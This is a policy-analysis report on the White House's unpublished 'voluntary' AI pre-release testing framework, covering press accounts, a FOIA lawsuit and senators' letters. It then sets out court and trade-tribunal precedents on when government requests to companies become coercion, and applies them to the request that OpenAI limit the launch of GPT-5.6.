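The Dumfries House Principles are published, so anyone can check a headline about them against the text. The White House completed a testing framework by August 1, 2026, under the June order. The administration calls this framework voluntary but has kept it secret from all but a small circle, so reporters, senators and campaigners have had to look for other evidence of what companies agreed to.

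### What reporters learned about the framework

The headline of CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* attributes the announcement to one official. A White House official conceded to Axios on August 3 that the framework was not classified, but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes the remark in the nonprofit's lawsuit to obtain the framework's text.

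On August 4, White House officials went over the framework with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. Three people familiar with the discussions said there were no plans to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Other unnamed sources described some of its terms to the same outlet, which reported them in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*:

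- The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition.
- It leaves out open models, and nothing in it restricts them once a developer has released them.
- The review lasts 30 days before release. Officials encouraged companies to send models that were nearly ready for the public.
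- The models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.

These terms mostly concern how the government would handle a model. They don't specify what happens to a developer that declines to submit one, or to a model that does badly in the review, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer is free to refuse.

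Second-hand accounts also lose detail. Axios reported that during the review "employees would be limited from accessing models", without saying whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, wrote that this seemed to mean the developer's own staff. If so, a company that volunteered could lose much of the use of its best model for a month. But the sentence could also refer to government employees, since Axios had reported that the rules for government access would deal with risks from insiders. The two readings imply very different burdens for companies that take part, and the original text would probably show which is correct.

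Reporters also disagreed about who had seen the framework before the meeting. Semafor wrote that morning that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had yet to see details. Politico reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft in late July and sent back edits, according to Fortune (2026). Both could be right if the final version differed from the draft. If Politico is right, three of the companies under review helped write the terms, which makes the framework somewhat more independent of government than rules that officials wrote alone.

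### What excluded developers said

Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that uninvited companies might not opt in because they didn't know enough about the framework. A company can hardly volunteer for terms it hasn't read. The article also said officials had told the invited firms about a public event planned for later that month to promote the framework.

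Smaller and open-source developers told Nolan they feared customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Companies that release open models weren't sure whether they could submit them. Others noted that exclusion could help firms trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles. The exclusion also seems to cover the open Chinese models that worry Washington most.

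The New York Times reported that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that Anthropic and OpenAI would persuade the White House to adopt tighter restrictions, and had quietly built a case for open models. *Trump’s AI Framework Is So Bad They Won’t Show You What’s In* (Masnick, 2026) quotes the report and suggests that the administration is hiding the framework's text because it would reveal whom officials allowed to write the rules. The exclusion of open models fits that theory, but it also has a more ordinary explanation: a review before release does little about models that anyone can already download.

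### The attempt to obtain the text

On August 7, Protect Democracy asked four federal agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to government records unless an exemption applies. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) sought the complete text within 20 business days. Three weeks later, only the Office of the National Cyber Director had addressed the substance of the request. The office said it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources", according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). The group sued on September 1.

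The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of October 30, the government said it was withholding all 30 records it had found, or 60 pages. But it had to list them, and *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a report on the small news site Bot Mutiny, describes the list.

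| Record | Length | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 pages | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and confidential government advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 pages | Confidential government advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers about trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 pages | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

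Some of these reasons are sound. A developer or a foreign government that knew the exact threshold on the classified benchmark could build a model to stay just below it. The messages draw on confidential customer lists. Even ARI, which organised the September letter asking the president to publish the framework, accepted that parts of it might have to stay secret.

The case for withholding all seven pages of the framework is weaker. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and Protect Democracy said it wasn't asking for the benchmark or the threshold. The national security exemption covers classified information, but the official in August described the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or that description may have been wrong. The exemption for internal advice is also hard to apply to a document that the White House went over with several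 companies. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by early November, and no text is known to have appeared since.

The list is still the best documentary evidence about who chooses trusted partners. According to Bot Mutiny, it describes the 28 records as messages identifying partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model". The records begin on June 25, the day Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government would approve customers one by one. They continue for two months after a White House official said that the companies alone decided the scope of releases.

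Developers sent officials lists of customers, and officials wrote back with a list of those they had cleared. That list does not show whether officials turned anyone down, or what would have happened to a developer that gave an uncleared customer access.

### What senators asked

On August 3, five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials about the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked nine questions, including how a company could appeal a restriction and which agencies made the decisions, and requested an unclassified answer within 30 days.

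Their seventh question asks what legal authority officials rely on when they tell a developer, "formally or informally", to change a model, including when they raise the prospect of an export control or another penalty. A full answer would show whether officials had attached threats to requests they called voluntary, but no public reply is known.

*Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two other Democrats, Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, wrote a letter in October about industry influence on the framework. A Chinese-language account by 李, *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策，要求披露监管框架修改过程*, adds that the senators set a deadline of October 19 and asked for records of meetings with companies, earlier drafts, and a 31-item questionnaire that the Office of the National Cyber Director had reportedly sent to the industry. They also asked what the government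 does when a model fails its tests.

The senators, citing press reports, wrote that the office's original plan in May was mandatory. It would have required a 60-day government evaluation and then 75 days of testing with a limited group of users. Officials could have blocked a model they considered too dangerous. Executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly objected, and the plan became voluntary.

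That account seems to conflict with the leaked draft that Trump declined to sign on May 21, which already offered a voluntary framework. But the mandatory plan may have predated that draft. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) noted that before the May draft some officials had publicly compared the intended system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines. If the senators' account is right, the government gave up a compulsory review because companies objected, and making it voluntary was a real concession. The earlier drafts would help to show this, but the administration has withheld the one draft it listed.

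Members of both parties have shown some interest in what CAISI publishes. In June a Republican senator, Budd (2026), asked the administration to let the centre publish its research as far as possible. In August a Democratic congressman, Khanna (2026), asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick why it had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

Some legislators would rather replace the voluntary system than investigate it. Senator Mark Warner, who signed the August letter, has introduced a bill that would require developers to submit models to the National Security Agency and penalize those that don't, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act in the House, told Nolan's newsletter that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

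### How news reports use the word

The table sets ten headlines beside the official description of each arrangement and the text that governs it. The headlines are examples, not a survey, and the table leaves out subheadings.

| Arrangement | Source | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| June order | Official phrase | "voluntary framework" |
| | Operative text | Developers "would be able to" give access for up to 30 days; the section authorises no mandatory licence |
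| | Lennett, Tech Policy Press | "Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order" |
| | The Next Web | "Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order" |
| | PPC Land | "Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished" |
| August framework | Official phrase | "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" |
| | Operative text | Unpublished |
| | CBS News | "Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says" |
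| | Axios | "White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps" |
| | Nolan, Fortune | "Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy" |
| | The Information | "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework" |
| The Accord | Official phrase | "morally binding" |
| | Operative text | Companies "are committed to doing this"; no penalties |
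| | Infosecurity Magazine | "Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord" |
| | CBS News | "Trump and major AI executives sign 'morally binding' voluntary controls" |
| | The Western Journal | "White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders" |

Only one of the ten headlines contains the word "voluntary". Most of the others are neutral, but two could mislead someone who reads only the headline. One uses the word "rulebook", which suggests rules that companies have to obey. The other, from PPC Land, could suggest that Trump had restored Biden's compulsory disclosures, although the article calls the new framework voluntary.

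The articles treat the word "voluntary" in one of three ways. Many repeat it as fact. For instance, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) states that the Accord "is voluntary". This claim is safe in the legal sense because the Accord's text is public and no law requires companies to follow it. The same claim about the August framework relies on the June order and officials' descriptions.

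Others qualify the word, as Semafor did with "nominally voluntary". A legal note on Mondaq calls the June framework "expressly voluntary" but says participation may prove "closer to de facto mandatory in practice", because a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation as well as national security scrutiny from the government.

A few writers reject the word altogether. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, whom Lennett quotes, wrote of the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" around the June order. Senator Bernie Sanders accepted the label and attacked the order, saying that it was "voluntary and does almost nothing to protect Americans". Both men dislike the order, but Sanders assumes that companies can refuse without much consequence, while Thierer assumes that they can't. A documented refusal would support Thierer if a penalty followed and Sanders if none did.

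### What each kind of evidence can show

| Tool | What it can show | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked memo | What a company told its own staff at the time | It gives one side's account, often in extracts |
| Unnamed source | Terms and events that nobody will discuss openly | Readers can't judge the source's motives or check the wording |
| Information request | That a document exists, its date, and the legal reasons for withholding it | It is slow and reaches government records, not the companies' own |
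| Questionnaire to signers | Which companies will repeat a promise on the record | Companies describe themselves, and silence is hard to interpret |
| Open letter | Who objects, and how broad the opposition is | The signers may know no more than the public |
| Hearing | Answers on the record, with follow-up questions | A witness can evade, and the majority party usually controls the agenda |

These tools work best together. Altman's memo was only one executive's account of a deal until the government's list of emails supported part of it. Reporters have learned less from questionnaires. When they asked companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments about their progress and plans, most of the useful replies described work the companies were glad to advertise.

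Open letters are easy to overrate. In June, The National reported that at least 100 AI executives, cybersecurity experts and academics had written to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, with concerns about the order against Anthropic. The signatories' expertise made the letter useful evidence about whether the flaw in Anthropic's model was serious, but it gave them no special knowledge of what officials had told the company in private.

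The 28 signers of ARI's September letter included Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that favours light regulation, and Public Citizen, a consumer group that usually wants more regulation. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that only a few people had seen the framework at that point. Groups that disagree about how much regulation AI needs still agreed that the public should be able to read the rules.

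Hearings can produce the clearest evidence that a government relies on voluntary arrangements. In 2023 a committee chairman publicly asked the British minister Michelle Donelan why there was no AI bill, and she cited voluntary testing in reply. The US Senate did much of its AI work that year in nine closed forums with technology executives. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) point out in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the press and the public could not assess what the executives claimed, and that the Senate released no comprehensive record.

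Democrats will control Congress from January 2027. The administration can ignore a letter from a senator in the minority, but a committee majority can issue a subpoena, which legally compels testimony or documents. The administration will then find it harder to avoid answering Warren and Blumenthal's questions about the framework, although the White House could fight a subpoena in court by claiming that the president's communications are privileged.

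A hearing's usefulness also depends on its subject. On December 3, Warren questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a Senate hearing and argued that the company showed why technology billionaires can't be trusted to police themselves. Nvidia signed the Accord, but the lawmakers were concerned about powerful chips reaching China. Mandatory export rules govern those chips, so the hearing revealed little about how companies treat voluntary safety promises.

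Hickok and Rotenberg cite a finding that more than half of voters in the 2026 midterm elections called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress. This doesn't show what voters think of voluntary arrangements, because the question combined safety with disputes over electricity and land and didn't ask whether companies should regulate themselves.

### Two ways to get the word wrong

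Both reporters and critics of the administration make the mistake of repeating the official label without checking it. A press release from Senator Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), condemns the secrecy of the government's decisions but refers to "the White House's voluntary pre-release review framework" as if its being voluntary were settled. ARI's letter also asks for the "voluntary AI framework", but claims that it gives the government "the power to deny or restrict access for the general public". If the government has that power over a company's release, the company is not free to refuse, and the letter should have questioned the label.

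The opposite mistake is to call an arrangement compulsory on weak evidence. The Next Web did this in July, based on CNBC's story about government approval of early users. The October list suggests that The Next Web's article was partly right, at least for trusted partners, but the list did not exist when the article came out.

Campaigners have similarly gone beyond the evidence. In court, Protect Democracy alleged that the framework operates under "unknown legal authorities", which is a fair reason to ask for documents. A day later, its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), a page for the public, said that the process had no legal authority "of any kind" and that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release their products. The group had sued to find out the legal basis, so it could not yet know that there was none. The October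 list also does not show officials deciding whether a company may release a model to the public.

The word "voluntary" also hides differences between arrangements. A week after its letter to Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) joined other groups in writing to the Senate, complaining that the leading developers' promises of transparency "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". That reasonably describes a company choosing what to publish about itself, but it fits OpenAI's June preview poorly, since officials were clearing the customers.

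Reporters can avoid both mistakes by stating facts that can be checked instead of just calling an arrangement "voluntary" or "mandatory". For the August framework, they could write that the White House describes it as voluntary, that the June order creates no licensing requirement, and that officials have not disclosed what happens to a developer that declines to take part.

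## How courts and trade tribunals decide whether an act was voluntary

Judges sometimes have to decide whether an arrangement is accurately described as "voluntary". The US Constitution's guarantees of free speech and privacy restrict governments, not private companies, and trade agreements bind only the governments that join them. When a company acts at an official's request and somebody else complains, the case can therefore depend on whether the act was the company's own or the state's.

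### Advice that a bookseller could not ignore

The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). In 1956 Rhode Island set up a commission to "encourage morality in youth". Its members voted on which books and magazines were "objectionable" for readers under 18, then wrote to the companies that distributed them. The commission couldn't ban a book or prosecute anyone.

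Max Silverstein & Sons, which distributed four New York publishers' paperbacks in most of the state, received at least 35 of these notices. In them, the commission typically asked for the firm's cooperation or thanked it in advance, mentioned the commission's duty to recommend prosecutions, and said that the police had copies of the list. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what the firm had done. The firm stopped filling orders for the listed titles and collected unsold copies from shops to avoid a court case.

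The state argued that the commission merely advised booksellers of their legal rights. The Court accepted that Silverstein could have ignored the notices without breaking any law. It still held that his compliance was not voluntary, because people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats".

The Court's main objection was that the notices had replaced obscenity prosecutions, in which a judge or jury would have had to decide whether a book was illegal. Rhode Island's attorney general admitted that several of the listed publications were legal. The commission offered publishers no hearing or appeal and never explained what was wrong with a title. Critics of the June 2026 AI measures similarly complained that the rules were unpublished and that there was no appeal.

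Officials may still talk to companies in private, because the Court left room for consultations that genuinely help a distributor obey a valid law. Justice Harlan, the only dissenter, thought the commission could easily correct its overbearing tone, and that a distributor who disagreed with it could go to court or wait to be prosecuted. His argument depends on a wholesaler being willing to take that risk over a few paperbacks.

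### How to tell a threat from an argument

The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the subject in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo had run New York's Department of Financial Services, which can investigate and penalise insurers. She met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's of London in February 2018, less than two weeks after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida.

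According to the National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns for gun rights, Vullo raised technical violations in the insurance market. She allegedly said she would be less interested in pursuing violations unrelated to the NRA if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and Lloyd's agreed. In April she sent letters encouraging insurers and banks to review their relationships with the NRA.

The appeals court had looked at four factors:

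1. The official's choice of words and tone.
2. Whether the official had regulatory authority over the recipient.
3. Whether the recipient perceived a threat.
4. Whether the official referred to adverse consequences.

The justices called such factors helpful "guideposts". A plaintiff must show that the official's conduct, seen in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. An official's power matters because people are less likely to disregard someone who can hurt them. The Court gave the example of a local group in New York, which would worry more about a stern letter from a federal prosecutor than about one from a school board in another state.

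The appeals court had found Vullo's letters even-handed in tone and saw her offer to Lloyd's as ordinary leniency. All nine justices disagreed because they read the letters together with the alleged meeting. They also held that an inducement can be as coercive as a threat. An official who promises to overlook violations in return for cooperation uses the same power as one who threatens to prosecute them.

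The Court ruled before trial, so it assumed that the NRA's account was true. Justice Jackson added in a separate opinion that coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment, since governments coerce people whenever they enforce a law. A plaintiff also has to show how the coercion violated someone's right to speak.

According to Wikipedia's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, still dismissed the NRA's suit in 2025. The judges found that Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was illegal.

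### The "voluntary" family viewing hour

In *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. FCC* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California described in unusual detail how officials can persuade an industry to regulate itself. In 1974, congressional committees told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, to act on sex and violence on television. One committee mentioned possible "punitive action" against the FCC if it didn't. The FCC's chairman, Richard Wiley, doubted that he could lawfully regulate programme content, so he asked the networks to do it.

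In October Wiley told broadcasters that if self-regulation failed, government action might be needed "whether you like it or whether I like it". His staff kept drafting formal measures, partly because network executives read about the drafts in the trade press. In November he met the heads of the three networks. An NBC executive recorded "not very veiled threats" in a memo, including a suggestion that stations might have to answer questions about sex and violence when they renewed their licences.

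By April 1975 the broadcasters' trade association had announced a policy of keeping programmes unsuitable for a family audience out of the early evening. A CBS vice president put the word "voluntary" in quotation marks when describing what Wiley had asked for.

Writers, directors, actors and producers sued. After a trial, Judge Warren Ferguson found that government pressure had substantially caused the policy. He held that the FCC may make suggestions, and a broadcaster may adopt one because it thinks the idea is wise, but the FCC may not attach threats to its suggestions or demand commitments to follow them.

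Ferguson also found that the FCC had broken the Administrative Procedure Act by making policy without public notice and comment. If that were acceptable, he wrote, officials could negotiate a policy with an industry, let the industry enforce it, and "mouth empty words of congratulation about self-regulation". The White House also wrote its AI testing framework without public comment, but the text is still secret, so the public cannot tell whether it contains anything like Wiley's threats.

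The Ninth Circuit vacated Ferguson's ruling in *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. American Broadcasting Co., Inc* (1979) because it thought the FCC should consider the claims first. It did not decide whether the networks' actions counted as the government's. The judges had reservations about Ferguson's reasoning, and noted that "jawboning", or informal pressure of this kind, had long been used throughout government. In 1983 the FCC concluded that its former chairman had not coerced anyone. Ferguson's findings are still useful as history, but they are not binding on any court.

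### When a company has its own reasons

Ferguson had internal memos that showed executives changing their minds under pressure. Plaintiffs seldom have such good evidence, and the lack of it mattered in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms such as Facebook and Twitter into suppressing posts about Covid-19 and elections. The officials had certainly pushed the platforms, and one White House aide who was unhappy with Facebook wrote that colleagues were "considering our options on what to do about it".

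The Court held, by six votes to three, that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue because they had not shown a sufficient personal stake in the case. They wanted an order to stop future pressure, so they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict at least one of them because of something an official did. Past restrictions could help show this only if the plaintiffs connected them to the officials. The Court required evidence that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform suppressed a plaintiff's posts on it.

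The plaintiffs mostly failed to make that connection. The platforms had "independent incentives" to remove false claims and had begun doing so before most of the contacts. Facebook, for example, expanded its Covid-19 rules in early February 2021, before White House officials began communicating with it. Platforms also told officials several times that a post the officials had flagged did not break the rules.

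The Court accepted that officials had played a role in at least some of the platforms' decisions. It did not hold that the platforms had acted voluntarily, and it expressly left open when government pressure turns a private decision into a government one.

### Drug tests that railways could choose not to give

In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), a union argued that all the tests under a set of Federal Railroad Administration safety rules were unconstitutional searches. According to LSD.Law, a site for law students, the rules required blood and urine tests for crews after major accidents, and allowed but did not require railways to test employees who had broken certain safety rules. Nobody had threatened the railways, and the Fourth Amendment restricts only the government's searches, so the Court had to decide whether the optional tests were the government's or the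 railways' own.

The U.S. Supreme Court treated the railways' tests as the government's too, because it found that the government had encouraged, endorsed and participated in the testing. The rules overrode state laws and union contracts that might have prevented the tests, and gave the agency a right to receive samples and results. They also barred railways from bargaining away their power to test. These provisions made clear that the government strongly preferred testing.

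The union still lost. The Court found the tests reasonable because an impaired train crew endangers the public, and only Justices Marshall and Brennan dissented, as Education Week (1989) reported. A court can therefore attribute a voluntary act to the government and still find it lawful.

*Skinner* also shows that an arrangement can be voluntary for a company but compulsory for the people it affects. A railway could decide not to test its workers, but a worker it chose to test had to comply or leave his post.

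The June order resembles the optional railway rules in that it invites developers to act, makes the government's preference plain and gives officials access to the result. But the government removed no legal barrier to testing, since developers could already share their models, and the order gives it no right to demand a test. A developer that consents to a test of its own model also has a much weaker complaint than a train driver who must give a urine sample.

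### Price guidance for chipmakers

Trade tribunals face a similar problem because a government can restrict trade by asking its companies to restrict it. In 1986 Japan promised the United States that it would keep its chipmakers from selling abroad at very low prices. No Japanese law prohibited exports below cost, but the trade ministry (MITI) asked companies not to make them and monitored their costs and export prices. The European Community complained under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), whose Article XI bars most export restrictions other than taxes and duties.

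Japan replied that its guidance was not legally binding and that the companies had limited exports in their own interest. The GATT panel rejected this defence in 1988. It noted that Article XI refers to "measures", a broader term than laws or regulations. It also accepted that not every official request is a measure, since relations between government and industry vary so much. A non-binding request would count if it passed two tests:

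1. There were reasonable grounds to believe that companies had sufficient incentives or disincentives to follow it.
2. The restriction depended essentially on government action or intervention.

The panel reasoned that if both were true, the guidance differed from a mandatory requirement only in form. It found that both were. MITI had made repeated direct requests, exporters had to report their prices by law, and the ministry used supply and demand forecasts to influence what companies did. The panel concluded that this structure put the greatest possible pressure on companies. It separately found that delays of up to three months in issuing export licences broke the same article.

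This test depends less on intentions than the one in *Vullo*. The panel had to find that companies had a reason to comply and that the restriction would not have worked without the government. It did not have to find that an official had threatened anyone.

### A label that nobody had to use

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which succeeded the GATT system, went further in a dispute between Mexico and the United States. American law let anyone sell tuna without a "dolphin-safe" label, but sellers had to meet the law's conditions to make any claim about dolphins on the tin. A false label counted as a deceptive practice under the FTC Act. Much of Mexico's tuna could not qualify for the label because Mexican boats caught it by encircling dolphins with nets.

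WTO rules distinguish technical regulations, which are mandatory, from standards, which are voluntary. In a dispute with Mexico over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, the United States argued that its labeling rules were a standard because sellers could choose not to use the label. One member of the panel agreed, but the majority did not. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body sided with the majority and called the rules a technical regulation, because they imposed a single definition of "dolphin-safe" and prohibited every competing claim. It also found that the rules treated Mexican tuna unfairly, but in 2018 it accepted the amended US rules.

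On this reasoning, an AI testing scheme could be optional to join and still be mandatory under WTO law. Suppose a country let developers skip its safety test but prohibited any statement about a product's safety unless the product had passed. Harbour could sell an untested product but could not tell customers about safety tests done by anyone else. The European code of practice differs because a company that rejects it may use other evidence to show that it complies with the AI Act.

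### What the tests share and where they conflict

None of these tribunals treated an act as voluntary just because no law required it. They also looked at how the arrangement worked, including who made the request, what else that body controlled, and what the company did next. They disagreed about how much further evidence they needed.

| Case | What can make the act the government's | Is a threat needed? | What if the company had its own reasons? |
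|---|---|---|---|
| *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* | Officials coerced a company into suppressing someone's speech | Yes, or an inducement that works like one | They may suggest that the company was persuaded |
| *Skinner* | The government encouraged, endorsed and took part in the act | No | They did not save the optional tests |
| Semiconductors | Companies had reason to comply, and the result depended on the government | No, if there were other strong incentives | They matter if the company would have acted anyway |
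| Tuna | The law controlled every alternative to the optional label | No | They are beside the point |

*Murthy* is missing from the table because the Court did not decide whether the acts were the government's or the companies' own. But because the Court required a specific link, a company's own motives matter far more in practice. Almost any company can give some business reason for doing what an official asked, and a plaintiff who can't see its internal documents will struggle to prove that the reason was secondary.

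These tests can therefore give different results for the same act. Suppose that Harbour, in the example from the start of this report, had already planned to take the trade ministry's safety test. The 1988 panel would probably have seen the delay to the export permit of Harbour's rival as a disincentive to refuse, but the second criterion would not be met because Harbour would have taken the test without the ministry's request. *Skinner* supports the opposite conclusion if the ministry promoted the test, removed obstacles to it and collected the results. Under *Vullo*, a judge would also ask whether anyone at the ministry had hinted at the permit and whether the case involved speech.

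These differences partly reflect what each rule protects. Under the First Amendment, officials must remain free to argue, so judges look for the point at which argument becomes a threat. Article XI protects trade, and a foreign competitor loses the same sales whether a ministry threatened or persuaded its exporters.

### The GPT-5.6 request under both tests

No court or trade panel is known to have ruled on the White House's request that OpenAI limit its launch of GPT-5.6, so any answer is analysis rather than settled law. The table applies the four factors from *Vullo* to the public record.

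| Factor | Evidence of coercion | Evidence of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Words and tone | Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" | OpenAI called it a request and its own response voluntary |
| Authority | Another part of the same administration had recently forced Anthropic's models off the market | The two offices that made the request did not issue that order |
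| Reaction | OpenAI gave up a planned open launch and waited for clearance | It also gave a safety reason and wanted a say in the permanent rules |
| Mention of consequences | Anthropic's models were still unavailable, so OpenAI could see what might happen | No published evidence shows that an official mentioned a penalty |

The second and third factors favour a finding of coercion. Under *Vullo*, a threat need not be explicit, and OpenAI would have known what had happened to Anthropic 12 days before Altman told his staff about the preview. But even if OpenAI feared the same treatment, that wouldn't prove that two White House offices were threatening to do what the Commerce Department had done for a different reason. The wording of the request could settle the matter, but it is not public.

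OpenAI could prove coercion and still lose under the First Amendment. Vullo allegedly wanted to weaken a group whose views she opposed, whereas the White House was apparently concerned about how people might misuse a powerful model. OpenAI would have to persuade a court that releasing a model is a form of speech and that officials were trying to suppress it. Ferguson's other ground, that officials made policy without public notice, looks more promising. But a single request to one company may not count as a rule, and the president's own offices are harder to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act than ordinary agencies.

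The 1988 test gives a clearer answer because its first criterion requires only reasonable grounds to believe that a company had enough incentive to comply. The treatment of Anthropic provides those grounds, especially for a company planning to go public. Meta's unrestricted launch in July is weak evidence against such an incentive, since it came after OpenAI had to decide and involved a less capable model.

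The second criterion is whether the limited launch depended on the government. If officials cleared customers individually, as Altman's memo described, it plainly did. OpenAI's best reply is that it chose the customers itself and only took feedback on their names. But the preview replaced an open launch that OpenAI had already planned, so it is hard to argue that the company would have limited the launch unprompted.

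The request probably meets both criteria of the 1988 test, while the case under *Vullo* is arguable but incomplete. The strongest objection to the first conclusion is that the panel was judging a system of repeated requests, compulsory reports and constant monitoring, whereas OpenAI received one known request, for a preview that lasted 12 days.

The test is also only an analogy here, because Article XI covers trade in goods and customers use GPT-5.6 as an online service. Even if the article applied, the United States could invoke GATT's national security exception. The test can help show whether OpenAI's decision was voluntary, but it doesn't show that the request broke trade law.

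### Why a company that complies seldom sues

The booksellers' case reached the U.S. Supreme Court because the publishers sued, not the distributor, Silverstein. The Court explained that a distributor who can't sell a few titles is unlikely to lose enough money to go to court over them, while a publisher loses its investment in the book. In *Vullo*, the Court similarly reasoned that intermediaries care less about the speaker's message than the speaker does, so they are less willing to anger a regulator.

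OpenAI is not an intermediary of that kind, because GPT-5.6 was its own product and the delay may have been expensive. But suing would have risked more than complying, because a lawsuit would have lasted far longer than the preview, and OpenAI would have needed the administration's goodwill for its next model before the lawsuit ended.

OpenAI would also have gained little by suing, because after July 8 there was no restriction left for a judge to lift. To get an order against future requests, OpenAI would need to show a real risk of another one. A company that keeps releasing models could do that, but it would need evidence about officials' plans. Damages would be even harder to get. The district court in the television case held that sovereign immunity, the rule that the government can't be sued without its consent, protected the FCC from paying damages. The NRA could seek damages from Vullo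 personally because she was a state official, but the Supreme Court has made such suits against federal officials very difficult.

A victory would mainly have set a precedent, which would have helped Anthropic, Google and Meta as much as OpenAI. This is the same free-rider problem that discourages companies from signing pledges.

Public statements create another obstacle. If a company has called its cooperation voluntary, perhaps to reassure investors or please officials, the government's lawyers can quote that against it. In the television case, Ferguson even held the networks liable for giving in. That part of his ruling was set aside with the rest, but it shows why executives might prefer not to describe themselves as victims of pressure.

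Large American law firms also split between complying and suing in their 2025 dispute with President Trump. Trump issued orders that restricted several firms' access to federal buildings and threatened their clients' government contracts. Nine firms made agreements with the White House, most before any order had named them, and promised free legal work worth nearly $1 billion in total. Four firms sued, and all four won in the district court. Judge Beryl Howell relied on *Vullo* in the first ruling, for Perkins Coie. The courts never had to decide whether the nine agreements were voluntary, because the firms did not challenge them in court.

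Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's blacklist but negotiated over the export order, which it is not known to have challenged in court. It had fewer legal grounds to challenge the order, because Congress has exempted export control decisions from most of the usual grounds for suing an agency. The controls ended after 18 days, probably before a lawsuit could have produced a final ruling.

That leaves outsiders to bring the cases, as the publishers and television writers did. A business that OpenAI turned away during the preview could link its loss to the government more easily than the plaintiffs in *Murthy* could, because OpenAI publicly confirmed that it had limited the launch at officials' request. But the business would need to show that it would otherwise have had access and that the government had violated one of its own rights, and companies have no general constitutional right to buy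 a new AI model as soon as it is ready.
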